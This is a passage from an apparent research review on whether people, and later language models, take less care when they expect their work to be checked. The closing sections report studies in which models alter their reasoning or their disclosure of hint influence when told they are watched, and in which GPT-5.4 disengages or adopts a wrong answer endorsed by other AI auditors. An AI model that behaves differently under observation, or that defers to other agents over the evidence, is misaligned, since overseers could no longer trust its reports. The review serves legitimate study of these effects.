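Bertović studied people examining ultrasonic images of metal components for flaws. The two experiments had 84 participants, three-quarters of them trainees in materials testing. In one experiment, the first inspectors believed that someone else would repeat their inspection, and they put in as much effort as when working alone. In the other, Bertović told some second inspectors that the first inspector was highly experienced, expecting them to relax, but reports that they performed better instead. Cymek describes the same experiment as finding no difference in detection. In both accounts, the second inspectors did not slacken, perhaps because they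 could see that the supposed expert had missed flaws, having found only 66% of them.

The first checker's reliability also mattered in document checking. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, had people look for errors in a document that somebody else might also check. By Cymek's account, the second person spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had gone first, but not when a less reliable person had.

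This study also contains the only hint that the first checker might relax. Bertović says that participants checked a transcript with 12 planted errors, and that a peer, a faculty member or a computer checked it either before or after them. People working alone made fewer errors than people with such a backup. But the comparison, as described, combines participants who checked first with those who checked second, so loafing by the second group could explain the difference. Conte and Jacobs concluded that a backup can either strengthen accountability or obscure it, depending on the backup's status.

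The clearest loafing appeared when two people did the same task at the same time. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 participants supervised an automated chemical process while doing two other jobs. They could verify each of the automation's 144 decisions by looking up the raw data. People working alone fully verified 112 decisions on average. Those who believed that a partner was doing the same task, and that only the team's score counted, fully verified 85, about 25% fewer.

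Between them, the two partners covered 125 decisions, not significantly more than one person working alone. If each had kept up the solo rate and chosen independently which decisions to verify, they would have covered about 137. The automation never failed during the session, so the experiment measured the drop in effort but could not measure missed failures.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) added the failures and tested identifiability directly. People who had a partner and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their teams did no better than one person. People who had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance after the session monitored about as carefully as people working alone, and their teams did better than individuals. This is good evidence for making each person's work traceable, since both groups had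 partners and differed in whether they expected individual feedback.

It is less clear why people relaxed in these studies but not as first inspectors in a sequence. One diligent person can often verify an automated system completely, so people may think their partner's work makes their own unnecessary. Someone searching for faint letters in noise has more reason to think both people are needed. But this difference doesn't obviously explain the blinded chemical-plant experiment, in which participants also handled several tasks at once and nobody relaxed.

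A machine can also inspect first. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), participants checked images of circuit boards, and those in the team condition saw the work of a robot called Panda. The sample was 42 students, according to The Psychologist. Participants found fewer defects when they worked with the robot, Onnasch said in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*. Those participants checked after the robot, so the result does not show how carefully people work when a machine will check them.

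### Double-checking in hospitals and industry

When a nurse calculates a drug dose, a second nurse often repeats the calculation. Interview studies that Cymek reviews report that this can reduce individual responsibility and effort, and that staff neglect the second check under time pressure and tend to defer to authority. Cymek considers this a very clear indication that loafing can occur. It is weaker evidence about the generator, because skipping the second check lowers q but does not change p, and deference mostly describes someone who accepts a colleague's answer.

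Interviews also record what staff believe about double-checking, which need not match how many errors they make. Few studies have measured error detection under double-checking in high-consequence work, and those few have not shown that two people detect more errors than one. This could be because the first person is careless, the second person is careless, or both are careful but misread the same chart in the same way.

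Double inspection has been studied more in mammography. In many screening programmes, two radiologists read each set of X-rays, looking for perhaps three to five cancers in every thousand cases. Some studies in Cymek's review found that double reading detected slightly more cancers than single reading, and others found no difference. In one study, the additional false alarms outweighed the extra detections. A Dutch study compared blinded and nonblinded double reading, and found that blinded reading detected marginally more cancers but also produced slightly more false alarms. This is consistent with Cymek's nonblinded experiment, in which the second inspectors rarely placed a false mark.

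None of this shows whether the first radiologist relaxes. Suppose one radiologist reading alone finds 70% of cancers and a pair finds 80%. Social loafing may have reduced each member of the pair to 55%, because two independent readers at that level would find 80% together. Or both may still find 70% each, with no loss of care, but often miss the same difficult cancers. The programme's detection rate is the same in both cases, so a study would have to compare the first reader's own results, or time spent per case, with and without a second reader. The mammography studies that Cymek reviewed did not separate first readers from second readers or measure effort directly.

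In industry the second inspection may be much less thorough than the first. German nuclear standards require the plant owner and an authorised inspector to carry out certain manual ultrasonic tests independently. Bertović learned from practitioners that the two inspectors often know each other, and that plants don't always have both do the whole inspection. Outside the nuclear industry, full double inspection is rare and the supervisor usually looks only at the report sheet. A first inspector who knows this has little reason to rely on the check, but one who doesn't may overestimate q. In the earlier worked example, overestimating q was enough to leave users worse off than with no check.

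### How much weight the null result can bear

None of the experiments clearly shows a first inspector slackening because a second would follow. Cymek's samples were small, with about 20 people in each group. Cymek calculated that they could reliably detect only large differences between groups, so a modest loss of care might have gone unnoticed.

In both experiments, first inspectors found more targets than people working alone. Under the usual statistical assumptions, Cymek's published means and test statistics imply a 95% range for the difference of 0.3 fewer to 2.0 more targets per block in the nonblinded experiment, and roughly zero to 1.8 more in the blinded one. A 25% loss, like the one among people monitoring automation together, would have meant about 0.9 fewer targets per block. Despite the small sample, the data are hard to reconcile with a loss that large, though a drop of a few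 percent remains possible in the nonblinded experiment.

The small sample is more of a problem for the second position. Second inspectors in the nonblinded experiment searched for 8% less time than people working alone. If that difference is real, an experiment of this size would usually fail to confirm it.

A more serious doubt is that the participants had little to lose. They received €20 for about an hour, and a missed letter harmed nobody. In the earlier model, this means L was close to zero even for people working alone, so a second inspector could hardly reduce it. Participants kept searching for some other reason, perhaps pride or a wish to please the experimenter, and having a partner did not remove it. A radiologist who fears missing a cancer has more to lose, and a good second reader could ease that fear. The results therefore count against the idea that people automatically slacken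 when someone will repeat their work, but they barely test whether people slacken when a check reduces what they stand to lose from their errors.

First inspectors also had little reason to think the check was good. Their partner was a stranger whose reliability they knew nothing about, and they knew firsthand how hard the task was. The moral hazard argument depends on what the generator believes about q. A better test would tell some first inspectors that their partner finds nearly everything and others that their partner finds very little.

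The participants in each experiment knew that researchers were recording them, and more than half were students. Robohub quotes Onnasch as saying that motivation tends to fall much further in longer, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. That seems plausible, although Onnasch was discussing people who work alongside a robot and had no shift data.

Inspection also differs from writing a report or a program. An inspector who misses a target doesn't know it is there and can save effort only by searching less, but a writer can leave a particular figure unverified and count on an editor to look it up. The second inspector in a blinded team has to repeat the whole search, whereas an editor starts from the draft and repairs it.

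False marks were the closest thing in Cymek's experiments to an error that someone else can easily repair, because a second inspector in the nonblinded condition could remove them with a click. First inspectors in that condition placed 3.84 false marks on average, compared with 1.58 for people working alone, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.221). If it is real, first inspectors may have been willing to mark doubtful spots and let their partners decide. They would then have made more false marks while searching the images at least as carefully as anyone else.

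## Do people write, code and decide less carefully when they expect review?

A programmer who is unsure whether a line of code works can test it, or submit it and let a reviewer find out. Inspectors rarely have this choice, so moral hazard should be easier to find among people who produce work than among people who inspect it. But most studies of programmers and writers score the work after a person or a tool has checked it, so we usually have to infer the quality of the first draft.

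### Programmers who could not run their own code

In the early 1980s IBM's Federal Systems Division developed a method called Cleanroom, in which programmers never run their own code. They read it, inspect it in groups and argue for its correctness on paper. Independent testers then run it on randomly chosen inputs to estimate its reliability, not to help debug it. Cleanroom's advocates believed that knowing these tests were coming would make programmers more disciplined, which is the opposite of moral hazard.

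In *Cleanroom Software Development*, Selby, Basili and Baker (1986) tried the Cleanroom method in a software design course at the University of Maryland. Fifteen teams, mostly of three students, had six weeks to write an electronic message system. The ten teams in the autumn 1982 class followed Cleanroom rules, while the five teams in the autumn 1983 class could run and debug their programs as usual. Every team also submitted a series of releases to an independent tester, who reported which test cases had failed. The main comparison uses 50 random test sessions on each team's final release.

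| | Cleanroom | Conventional | p (one-tailed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements met | 82.5% | 60.0% | 0.088 |
| Tests passed, ignoring repeats of a failure | 92.5% | 80.8% | 0.055 |
| Tests passed, counting every failure | 78.7% | 59.2% | 0.134 |
| Releases delivered | 4.1 | 2.6 | 0.006 |
| Hours connected to the computer | 41.0 | 71.3 | 0.089 |

The Cleanroom teams did better on all three measures of quality, but only the difference in releases is statistically clear. One of the conventional teams was a single experienced programmer whose system did poorly. Without that programmer, the p-value rises to 0.197 for requirements met and to 0.128 for tests passed (ignoring repeats).

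The two groups also took the course in different years. Selby and colleagues thought any resulting bias favoured the conventional teams, who learned modular design earlier in the term from a lecturer teaching the course for the second time. But Selby tested all the programs, must have known which group each came from, and scored the requirements by a measure that the report calls subjective.

Even a clean result would be weak evidence about the effect of relying on someone else's check, because both groups expected the independent tests. A team that failed those tests had to make repairs before the next release, and the project counted towards the students' grades. The Cleanroom students could not look for bugs by running their own programs. A conventional team that found a bug this way lost only the time it spent debugging.

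Losing that check seems to have changed how some students worked. Of the 28 who answered a survey, 17 said being unable to test had changed their design and coding style, usually only in part, and some said they checked their code very carefully for mistakes. The other 11 reported no effect. The conventional teams estimated they spent 39% of their checking time reading and reviewing code and 61% testing it. So the Cleanroom students may have moved effort from testing to reading without taking more care overall.

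The experiment also did not compare first-pass quality. By the final release, each team had already received the tester's reports on its earlier releases. Selby and colleagues remark that these early tests must have revealed most of the faults that the Cleanroom developers had overlooked. Failures on the first release would have been a much better measure of how carefully the students had written the code.

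Cleanroom did not become standard practice. *Cleanroom experience*, a web page hosted by the University of St Andrews, describes considerable interest in the late 1990s but no recent reports of use. Most reports of success came from the method's developers, and it is unclear whether less skilled or less committed engineers could make it work.

### Code that an AI tool writes and a colleague reviews

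Developers who use AI tools can now submit code they have barely read. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts about low-quality AI output. One reviewer reported feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Another asked some colleagues whether they knew what their code did, learned that they didn't, and refused to approve it. One team of six reviewers was receiving 30 pull requests a day.

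The developers in these posts apparently left the first careful reading to the reviewer, who bore most of the burden. But Baltes and colleagues found the posts by searching for the phrase "ai slop", so they collected complaints and can't show how common the behaviour is. Nobody examined the code itself. The developers also may not have been relying on review, since someone who submits code without understanding it might do the same on a project with no reviewers.

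*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) compares reviewers' time to a shared pasture, and contributors to herders who each gain from adding another animal. This problem differs from moral hazard because it can arise even if contributors take as much care as before. Enough extra contributions will exhaust the reviewers and lower q without changing p.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers authored an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

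Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, doubling each reviewer's load. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review grew from about 19% to 84%.

Quality held up by the usual measures. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, but this means the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. Given the monthly averages above, each developer had about 1.9 unmerged pull requests per month at the start and 6.6 at the end. Reviewers may have rejected more bad code, developers may have abandoned more experiments, or both.

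A flat revert rate does not show that first drafts were as good as before. For a developer to revert a change because of an error, the change has to contain one, the review has to miss it, and somebody has to notice it later and decide to undo the change instead of patching it. If r is the share of escaped errors that end in a revert, the revert rate is roughly p(1 − q)r. With invented numbers, four quite different situations give the same revert rate:

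| Situation | p | q | r | Escaped errors | Reverts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 10% | 0.6 | 0.25 | 4% | 1% |
| Worse drafts, better review | 20% | 0.8 | 0.25 | 4% | 1% |
| Worse drafts, more patching | 20% | 0.6 | 0.125 | 8% | 1% |
| Better drafts, weaker review | 5% | 0.2 | 0.25 | 4% | 1% |

At this company both q and r could have changed. People read less of the code and automated reviewers read more, so the catch rate could have risen or fallen. AI tools also make writing a patch less work, which would lower r. He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They found no sign that developers opened bug fixes unusually often in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, though this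 test was coarse because they had no data on which files each change touched. They conclude only that a sudden drop in quality is unlikely, and warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability.

People who submitted AI-labelled changes did bear some of the burden of review. After the mandate, these changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of revision, so the people submitting them don't appear to have done much extra rework.

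None of this tests moral hazard directly, because the developers got a new tool, a public target and a different kind of review at around the same time.

Comparing reviewed and unreviewed code doesn't show how good the first drafts were either. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites a finding by Bavota and Russo that unreviewed changes are more than twice as likely to introduce bugs. A ratio of exactly two could arise if authors were equally careful in both cases and reviewers caught half of their errors. It could also arise if authors made twice as many errors when they expected review and reviewers caught three-quarters of them.

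In some projects, contributors have little review to rely on. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with an AI tool were closed without any explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members of the project. If these contributors write careless code, strong review can't be the cause, though they may still believe that someone is checking their work.

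Reviewers can also refuse to do an author's checking. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, practitioners said they were willing to review AI-authored code if the change was limited in scope, the author had validated it beyond the automatic tests, and somebody would take responsibility for it after merging. Otherwise they might postpone or reject it. The survey also cites Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub projects. Of these policies, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Such rules increase C, because an author who hands over unchecked code risks having it returned unread.

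### Proofreading with a spell-checker

Fixing an error that a spell-checker has underlined takes almost no effort, often just a click. Under the moral hazard argument, people should therefore look less carefully for the kinds of mistake that they expect the software to find.

Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at the University of Pittsburgh, tested how people proofread with spelling and grammar software. According to *Beware the spelling checker*, a short summary of the study, 33 undergraduates proofread a one-page business letter, half with Microsoft Word's spelling and grammar tools and half without. Without the tools, students with higher verbal scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, made 5 errors on average, and those with lower scores made 12.3. With the tools, the higher scorers averaged 16 errors and the lower scorers 17.

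The stronger students lost the most, as one would expect if they had stopped using their own skill. Galletta attributed the losses to people coming to rely on the software. If so, they overestimated q.

But the software could also have done harm by giving bad advice. WORLD's *Bouncing spell check* adds that the software flagged correct phrases and prompted students to introduce mistakes into the letter. A student who accepts a bad suggestion is trusting the check too much, which is different from leaving an error for the check to find. To separate the two, researchers could count errors left in unflagged passages, which would suggest less careful reading, and new errors in flagged passages, which would suggest bad advice.

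The groups were also small, with about eight students in each if the scores divided them evenly. The students corrected a letter they had been given, and the experiment measured the letter after both the student and the software had worked on it, so it did not test how carefully students write a first draft.

### Captions for a human or for ChatGPT

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) measured first drafts directly. They recruited 208 people online to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 pictures of daily life. They told 103 of them that a graduate student would judge the captions, and the other 105 that ChatGPT would. Neither group knew about the other. Participants received $8, plus $1 for each caption ranked in the top 30% for its picture.

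In both groups, a writer whose caption was weak lost the chance of a dollar. Nobody repaired the captions or sent them back. Afterwards, ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption for interest, effort and accuracy, up to a total of nine points.

| | Expected a human judge | Expected ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length, characters | 229 | 251 |
| Time per caption, seconds | 94 | 85 |
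| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions, by 27.8% of a standard deviation. ChatGPT graded their captions lower, but the graduate students graded them slightly higher.

Caption length explains much of the disagreement between the student graders and ChatGPT. An extra 100 characters went with about one more point from the students and half a point more from ChatGPT. The captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer, so length alone would have raised their grades by about 0.22 points from the students and 0.11 points from ChatGPT. The students graded them only 0.10 points higher, and ChatGPT graded them 0.27 points lower. When Almog and colleagues controlled for length, both kinds of grader rated these captions lower, by between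 12.1% and 20.5% of a standard deviation.

This adjusted result supports the claim that people take less care over each sentence when a machine will judge it. But the type of judge participants were assigned also affected how much they wrote, so adjusting for length may compare different kinds of people. Someone who writes 250 characters for a human judge may be keener than someone who writes 250 for ChatGPT. A buyer who likes detailed captions would also have no reason to discount the extra length. Without the adjustment, the students graded the captions written for ChatGPT no worse than those written for a human.

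Almog and colleagues treated pasted text as a sign of outside help, such as a chatbot writing the caption. The graduate students gave higher grades to captions with pasted text. When pasted and unpasted captions were compared separately, the grades no longer differed significantly between the two groups, and the difference in writing time also disappeared. Some participants who expected ChatGPT may therefore have saved effort by switching to another generator, which could produce a caption as good as their own or better.

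A fixed share of captions won the bonus under each judge, so expecting ChatGPT to mark leniently gave participants no reason to try less hard. A more likely explanation is that people care more about a human's opinion. Participants rated how happy a high score made them, apart from the money, at an average of 4.41 out of 5 with a human judge and 4.09 with ChatGPT. They may also have expected the two judges to like different things, since those writing for a human kept their captions short even though the human graders preferred longer ones.

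The experiment shows that two checks with the same financial consequences can produce different first drafts, so C in the earlier model has to include embarrassment and pride as well as money and rework. It can't show whether people take less care when they expect a judge than when they expect none, because every participant expected some judge.

### Having to justify a decision

Psychologists use the term accountability for the expectation that one may have to explain one's actions to others. Lerner and Tetlock's review of the research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), concluded that accountability can make people think harder and more self-critically, but only under certain conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify themselves. They should not know their audience's own views. The audience should be well informed, have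 a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached the decision.

When these conditions fail, people who expect to explain themselves to an audience whose views they know tend to move towards those views. Those who learn of the audience only after committing themselves tend to look for reasons why they were right. A generator that knows its reviewer's tastes may therefore put its effort into pleasing the reviewer.

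Interviews with software engineers are consistent with the idea that people take more care when they expect review. In *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024), interviewees said that knowing their code would be reviewed motivated them to meet their colleagues' expectations. One described review as a form of judgement. Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025), in *Accountability in Code Review*, interviewed 16 engineers and found four sources of their sense of accountability: personal standards, professional integrity, pride in their code and concern for their reputation.

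Alami and colleagues then ran four focus groups of five or six engineers. Each group first reviewed code together, then used a language model as the reviewer. With human reviewers, the group came to share responsibility for the code. The language model disrupted this, and the engineers did not feel they could be accountable to it. Of the four motives, reputation depends most obviously on who is reviewing, while the other three could survive a change of reviewer. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) also found that engineers working with a language model still felt responsible to their own professional standards, and one said they always verified ChatGPT's output before acting on it.

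This evidence is about how engineers feel, and they may describe themselves as more conscientious than they are. Alami and colleagues added the focus groups partly for that reason, but the groups reviewed existing code, so they couldn't show whether anyone had written it more carefully because they expected a review.

Other work suggests that too much checking can reduce effort. Almog and colleagues cite a proposal by the economist Bruno Frey that monitoring weakens people's own motivation to work, and an experiment by Dickinson and Villeval in which monitoring reduced effort once it passed a certain level. If monitoring reduces effort by weakening motivation, people may work less even when they don't expect anyone to fix their mistakes. Larger penalties for caught errors might then fail to restore their care, or might even reduce it further.

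Professional tennis comes closer to a direct test. Umpires' calls had no formal review until the introduction of Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball and can overrule them. This allows a comparison between a check and no check, which the captioning experiment lacked. In *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (2024), Almog and three co-authors found that umpires made fewer mistakes overall under Hawk-Eye review and became more inclined to call close balls in.

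A simple moral hazard argument predicts the opposite, because the check repairs the error. The likely reason for the difference is that an umpire overruled by Hawk-Eye is shown to be wrong in front of a full stadium, while an uncaught mistake remains open to dispute. In the earlier model, C was probably greater than L. The evidence comes from a comparison over time in one unusual job, so it doesn't establish how people respond to a reviewer who corrects their work in private.

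In auditing, a more ordinary case, junior auditors record their tests and conclusions in working papers, which a more senior colleague reads before the firm signs its opinion. The juniors know about the review in advance, the reviewer is well informed, and the juniors usually have to answer the reviewer's questions. Lerner and Tetlock's conditions would therefore favour more care, except that juniors often know what their reviewer likes to see and may focus on documenting the work well at the expense of the work itself. To test this, an experiment would need to score the juniors' judgements and their paperwork separately, before the reviewer changed either.

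### Legislators who expect a court to review their laws

In American constitutional law, the argument that a later check encourages carelessness dates back to at least 1893, when the legal scholar James Bradley Thayer wrote that legislatures were growing used to leaving constitutional limits to the courts. He also thought they were falling into the habit of assuming that anything constitutional was acceptable.

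Thayer's first complaint describes ordinary moral hazard. A legislator who expects judges to strike down an unconstitutional provision has less reason to study the constitution before voting. Better judges would reduce the resulting harm, but they wouldn't help with his second complaint, which concerns errors the court doesn't check for. A law can be constitutional and still be unjust or foolish, and legislators who treat the court's approval as sufficient may stop asking whether it is either.

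The opposing argument is that judicial review gives legislators a reason to take care, since they lose any statute that a court strikes down. An unconstitutional law that no court strikes down may do its supporters no harm, and may even be popular. C would then exceed L, as it probably did for the umpires. But some legislators may care more about having voted for a popular bill than about whether it survives. They can take credit for passing it and blame the judges if they strike it down, so a caught error does them very little harm.

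These incentives can differ between two legislators voting on the same bill, and we can't tell them apart by counting the statutes that courts strike down. A low count could mean that legislators draft carefully or that judges are deferential. One could instead compare how thoroughly committees examine constitutional questions that courts will hear with how thoroughly they examine those that courts decline to decide. But these questions differ in more than the prospect of review. Courts tend not to rule on foreign affairs or the legislature's internal procedures, and legislators may have their own reasons for treating those subjects with more or less care.

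## Does a language model answer worse when told that its answer will be checked?

A language model is easier to experiment on than a radiologist or a legislator because it keeps nothing from earlier conversations unless someone supplies it. An experimenter can give a model the same tasks twice, adding one sentence the second time to tell it that an editor will correct any mistakes. The experimenter then compares first-attempt accuracy, the share of tasks the model gets right before any revision. If accuracy falls, the added sentence has made the drafts worse.

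As of October 2026, we have found no published experiment of exactly this kind. Several are similar, but they also change something else in the prompt or measure something other than the accuracy of a first answer.

The earlier model of costs gives no reason to expect any response unless the prompt states payoffs, as Malenfant's did. But models learn from human writing and human ratings, and people do respond to review. This leaves three rival predictions:

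- **Imitated slackness.** People often leave gaps in a draft for an editor to fill, and a model could reproduce that habit. Its accuracy would fall, perhaps most when the checker sounds very good.
- **Imitated care.** People who expect an examiner tend to show their work and hedge. A model would then write longer and more cautious answers, which might or might not be more accurate.
- **No response.** The sentence has no bearing on the problem, so the model answers as before.

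The wording of the prompt should matter, because "an examiner will grade this" implies a penalty for a caught error, while "an editor will fix this" does not. Most studies use wording closer to the first, so they are better tests of whether a model imitates the care people take when they are graded than of whether it takes less care when someone else will fix its errors.

### Prompts that say someone is watching

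In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave arithmetic problems to GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model. In one comparison, one prompt looked like an exam, with a rubric-style header and a request to show the working, and the other casually asked for just the answer. In another comparison, the "watched" prompt said that someone would review the reasoning and asked for steps, while the "unwatched" prompt asked for the final answer as briefly as possible. The model ran at medium and high reasoning settings.

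| Comparison | Runs per prompt | Extra reasoning, characters | Change in accuracy | Change in correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam or casual, medium | 50 | +363 | +2 points | +1 |
| Exam or casual, high | 50 | +296 | +12 points | +6 |
| Watched or unwatched, medium | 24 | about +1,300 | −4 points | −1 |
| Watched or unwatched, high | 24 | about +1,100 | +8 points | +2 |

The reasoning grew every time, but accuracy differed by only a few answers. Together, the exam-like and watched prompts produced eight more correct answers than the others in 148 runs, which could easily be chance. Accuracy did not rise much more on the kinds of problem where the reasoning grew most than on the rest. In a further comparison, with the exam-style header in Urdu, the model got two more answers right out of 24 at the medium setting and three fewer at the high setting.

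Even the longer reasoning may be mostly a result of the instructions rather than of being watched, because the watched prompt asked for steps and the unwatched one asked for brevity.

A code-repair task in the same study gives a better idea of where any extra care might go. The model had to return a corrected snippet inside a marked block and write nothing outside it. At the high setting, the exam-like prompt raised the share of replies in the correct format by 26 percentage points, or about five of 19 items, but did not change the share of replies whose code passed an automatic pattern check. Similarly, the government agency in the earlier oversight model put its extra effort into the part of the work that the overseer could see.

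*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested a plainer notice on 11 models. Each multiple-choice question contained a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a user who is usually correct believed that answer. Mehta recorded whether the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Without a notice, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. When the prompt added that someone was monitoring and logging their reasoning, they mentioned it in 21.8% of 1,911 trials, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.38). The notice also asked the models to describe their reasoning accurately, which should, if anything, have raised the rate.

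The rate rose for some models, such as Claude Opus 4 (from 7% to 15%), and fell for others, such as Kimi K2 Thinking (from 29% to 25%). With roughly 200 trials or fewer per model under each prompt, a few differences of this size would not be surprising.

Mehta then compared five versions of the notice in 1,100 further trials.

| What the notice said | Trials in which the model mentioned the hint |
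| --- | --- |
| A safety researcher will review the reasoning | 30.5% |
| Someone is monitoring and logging the reasoning | 33.2% |
| Transparent reasoning will get higher ratings | 37.3% |
| Reviewers will flag hidden influences | 39.1% |
| All of these together | 39.5% |

The two versions that mention a reward or a penalty did better than the two that mention only observation, which would fit the idea that stated consequences matter more than being watched. But if Mehta divided the trials evenly, each version had 220, and the gap between the plain notice and the combined one could be due to chance.

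These rates measure disclosure, not accuracy. A model can admit to following a bad hint and still get the question wrong, or silently ignore the hint and get it right. Mehta scored accuracy in one follow-up experiment and found 43.6% without the notice and 44.1% with it, a difference of about one question in 220. The questions differed between the two prompts, and with samples of this size the experiment could have missed a change of about nine points in either direction.

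None of these prompts includes an offer to correct the model's answer. Even a model that slacked off exactly when people do might still answer carefully if a reviewer would only read and judge its answer.

### A prompt that promises correction

The closest thing to the missing experiment is a control condition in a study of group pressure, *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 22,500 runs. There were no real auditors, but the prompt told the model that one or more auditors, named as particular AI models, would evaluate its output and correct any logical errors.

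Shehata and Li took 100 texts from each of three benchmarks: GAIA (which tests general AI assistants), SWE-bench (software bug reports) and Multi-Challenge (long conversations). They used these texts only as background and scored the model on an invented task, in which it had to find an ID by linking three facts scattered among 500 tokens of random system logs. For example, it might have to link a login session to a token, and the token to a signature. Every prompt also began with a wrong ID, presented as an unverified first guess.

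The prompt included no information about what the auditor believed when there was only one, but with two or more it included a statement that the auditors had already agreed on the wrong ID.

| Background | Model | No auditor | One auditor | Two auditors backing the wrong ID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GAIA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 95% | 59% |
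| GAIA | GPT-5.4 | 100% | 96% | 43% |
| SWE-bench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SWE-bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| SWE-bench | GPT-5.4 | 100% | 97% | 23% |
| Multi-Challenge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| Multi-Challenge | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| Multi-Challenge | GPT-5.4 | 98% | 25% | 9% |

The relevant comparison for moral hazard is between no auditor and one auditor. In eight of the nine rows, accuracy stays the same or falls by up to four points, and Shehata and Li's tests found none of these changes significant. Accuracy never rises, but in five rows it could not, because it started at 100%. A modest loss is still possible. For Gemini on Multi-Challenge, the 95% range runs from a fall of 12 points to a rise of four, if the runs are treated as independent.

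Although Gemini's average changed little, its results varied widely with the auditor. It found the right ID in 95% of runs when the auditor was GPT-5.4, 78% when it was Claude and 76% when it was another Gemini. These prompts differed only in the auditor's name, so Gemini did respond to the announcement, though it is hard to see why its care would depend on the name.

The exception is GPT-5.4 on Multi-Challenge, where accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. It adopted the wrong ID in only 7% of those runs, and in most of the others it gave no correct ID. Shehata and Li call this disengagement. A model imitating slackness might behave this way, leaving the lookup undone because it expected someone else to finish the job. Accuracy here also varied with the auditor's name. GPT-5.4 scored 37% with another GPT-5.4 as auditor, 27% with Gemini and 10% with Claude, which Shehata and Li rank as the most authoritative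 of the three. This order is consistent with slackness, which would predict the least work for the most trusted checker.

However, GPT-5.4 lost only three or four points on the other two backgrounds with the same kind of announcement. Multi-Challenge may also have made the task unclear. Claude scored 52% there with no auditor, and its replies mentioned the wrong ID in the same share of runs. It seems to have done the lookup for about half of the texts and something else, perhaps continuing the conversation, for the rest. The announcement may have led GPT-5.4 to do the lookup for fewer texts. Shehata and Li don't print the prompt's wording, so it is hard to say how likely that is. Replacing the announcement with an irrelevant sentence of the same length would help to settle it.

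### Auditors who endorse a wrong answer

In Shehata and Li's best-known result, GPT-5.4's accuracy on GAIA fell from 100% to 43% with two auditors. They call this cognitive loafing, by analogy with social loafing. But their "loafing rate" counts how often a model adopts the wrong ID, so it measures agreement with the auditors rather than effort.

The auditors in this condition not only promised to check the answer but also supplied a wrong ID as the answer and vouched for it. The prompt contained the same wrong ID when there were no auditors, but no model then adopted it in more than 2% of runs. After two auditors endorsed it, GPT-5.4 adopted it in 46% of GAIA runs and 74% of SWE-bench runs. Conformity explains this increase more directly than reliance on a later check does.

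Two further details favour conformity as the explanation. On SWE-bench, another model rated how much of the relevant log evidence GPT-5.4 cited in its reasoning. With two auditors, the rating fell from 4.94 to 3.40 out of 5, a much smaller drop than in accuracy. GPT-5.4 had therefore often found a good part of the evidence before giving the wrong answer. On GAIA, accuracy rose slightly as the group grew, to 50% with three auditors and 53% with five. If sharing responsibility with more auditors made GPT-5.4 less careful, accuracy should have kept falling, although the mix of named auditors also changed.

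Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed consistently across conditions and almost never adopted the wrong ID. It scored 100% on GAIA and SWE-bench in every condition, so the task may have been too easy to reveal a small loss of care. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) studies this kind of pressure under a more suitable name, examining how a group of mistaken peers influences a single agent.

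Groups of models can also do poorly without any member reducing its effort. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which takes its title from the rope-pulling tests described earlier, fits the curve N^(t−1) to the output per member of a group of N, where t = 1 means no loss. For human groups, t was between 0.49 and 0.90, while for models debating a question it was at most 0.13. At these values, each person in a group of eight contributes 35% to 81% of what they would alone, and each model at most about 16%.

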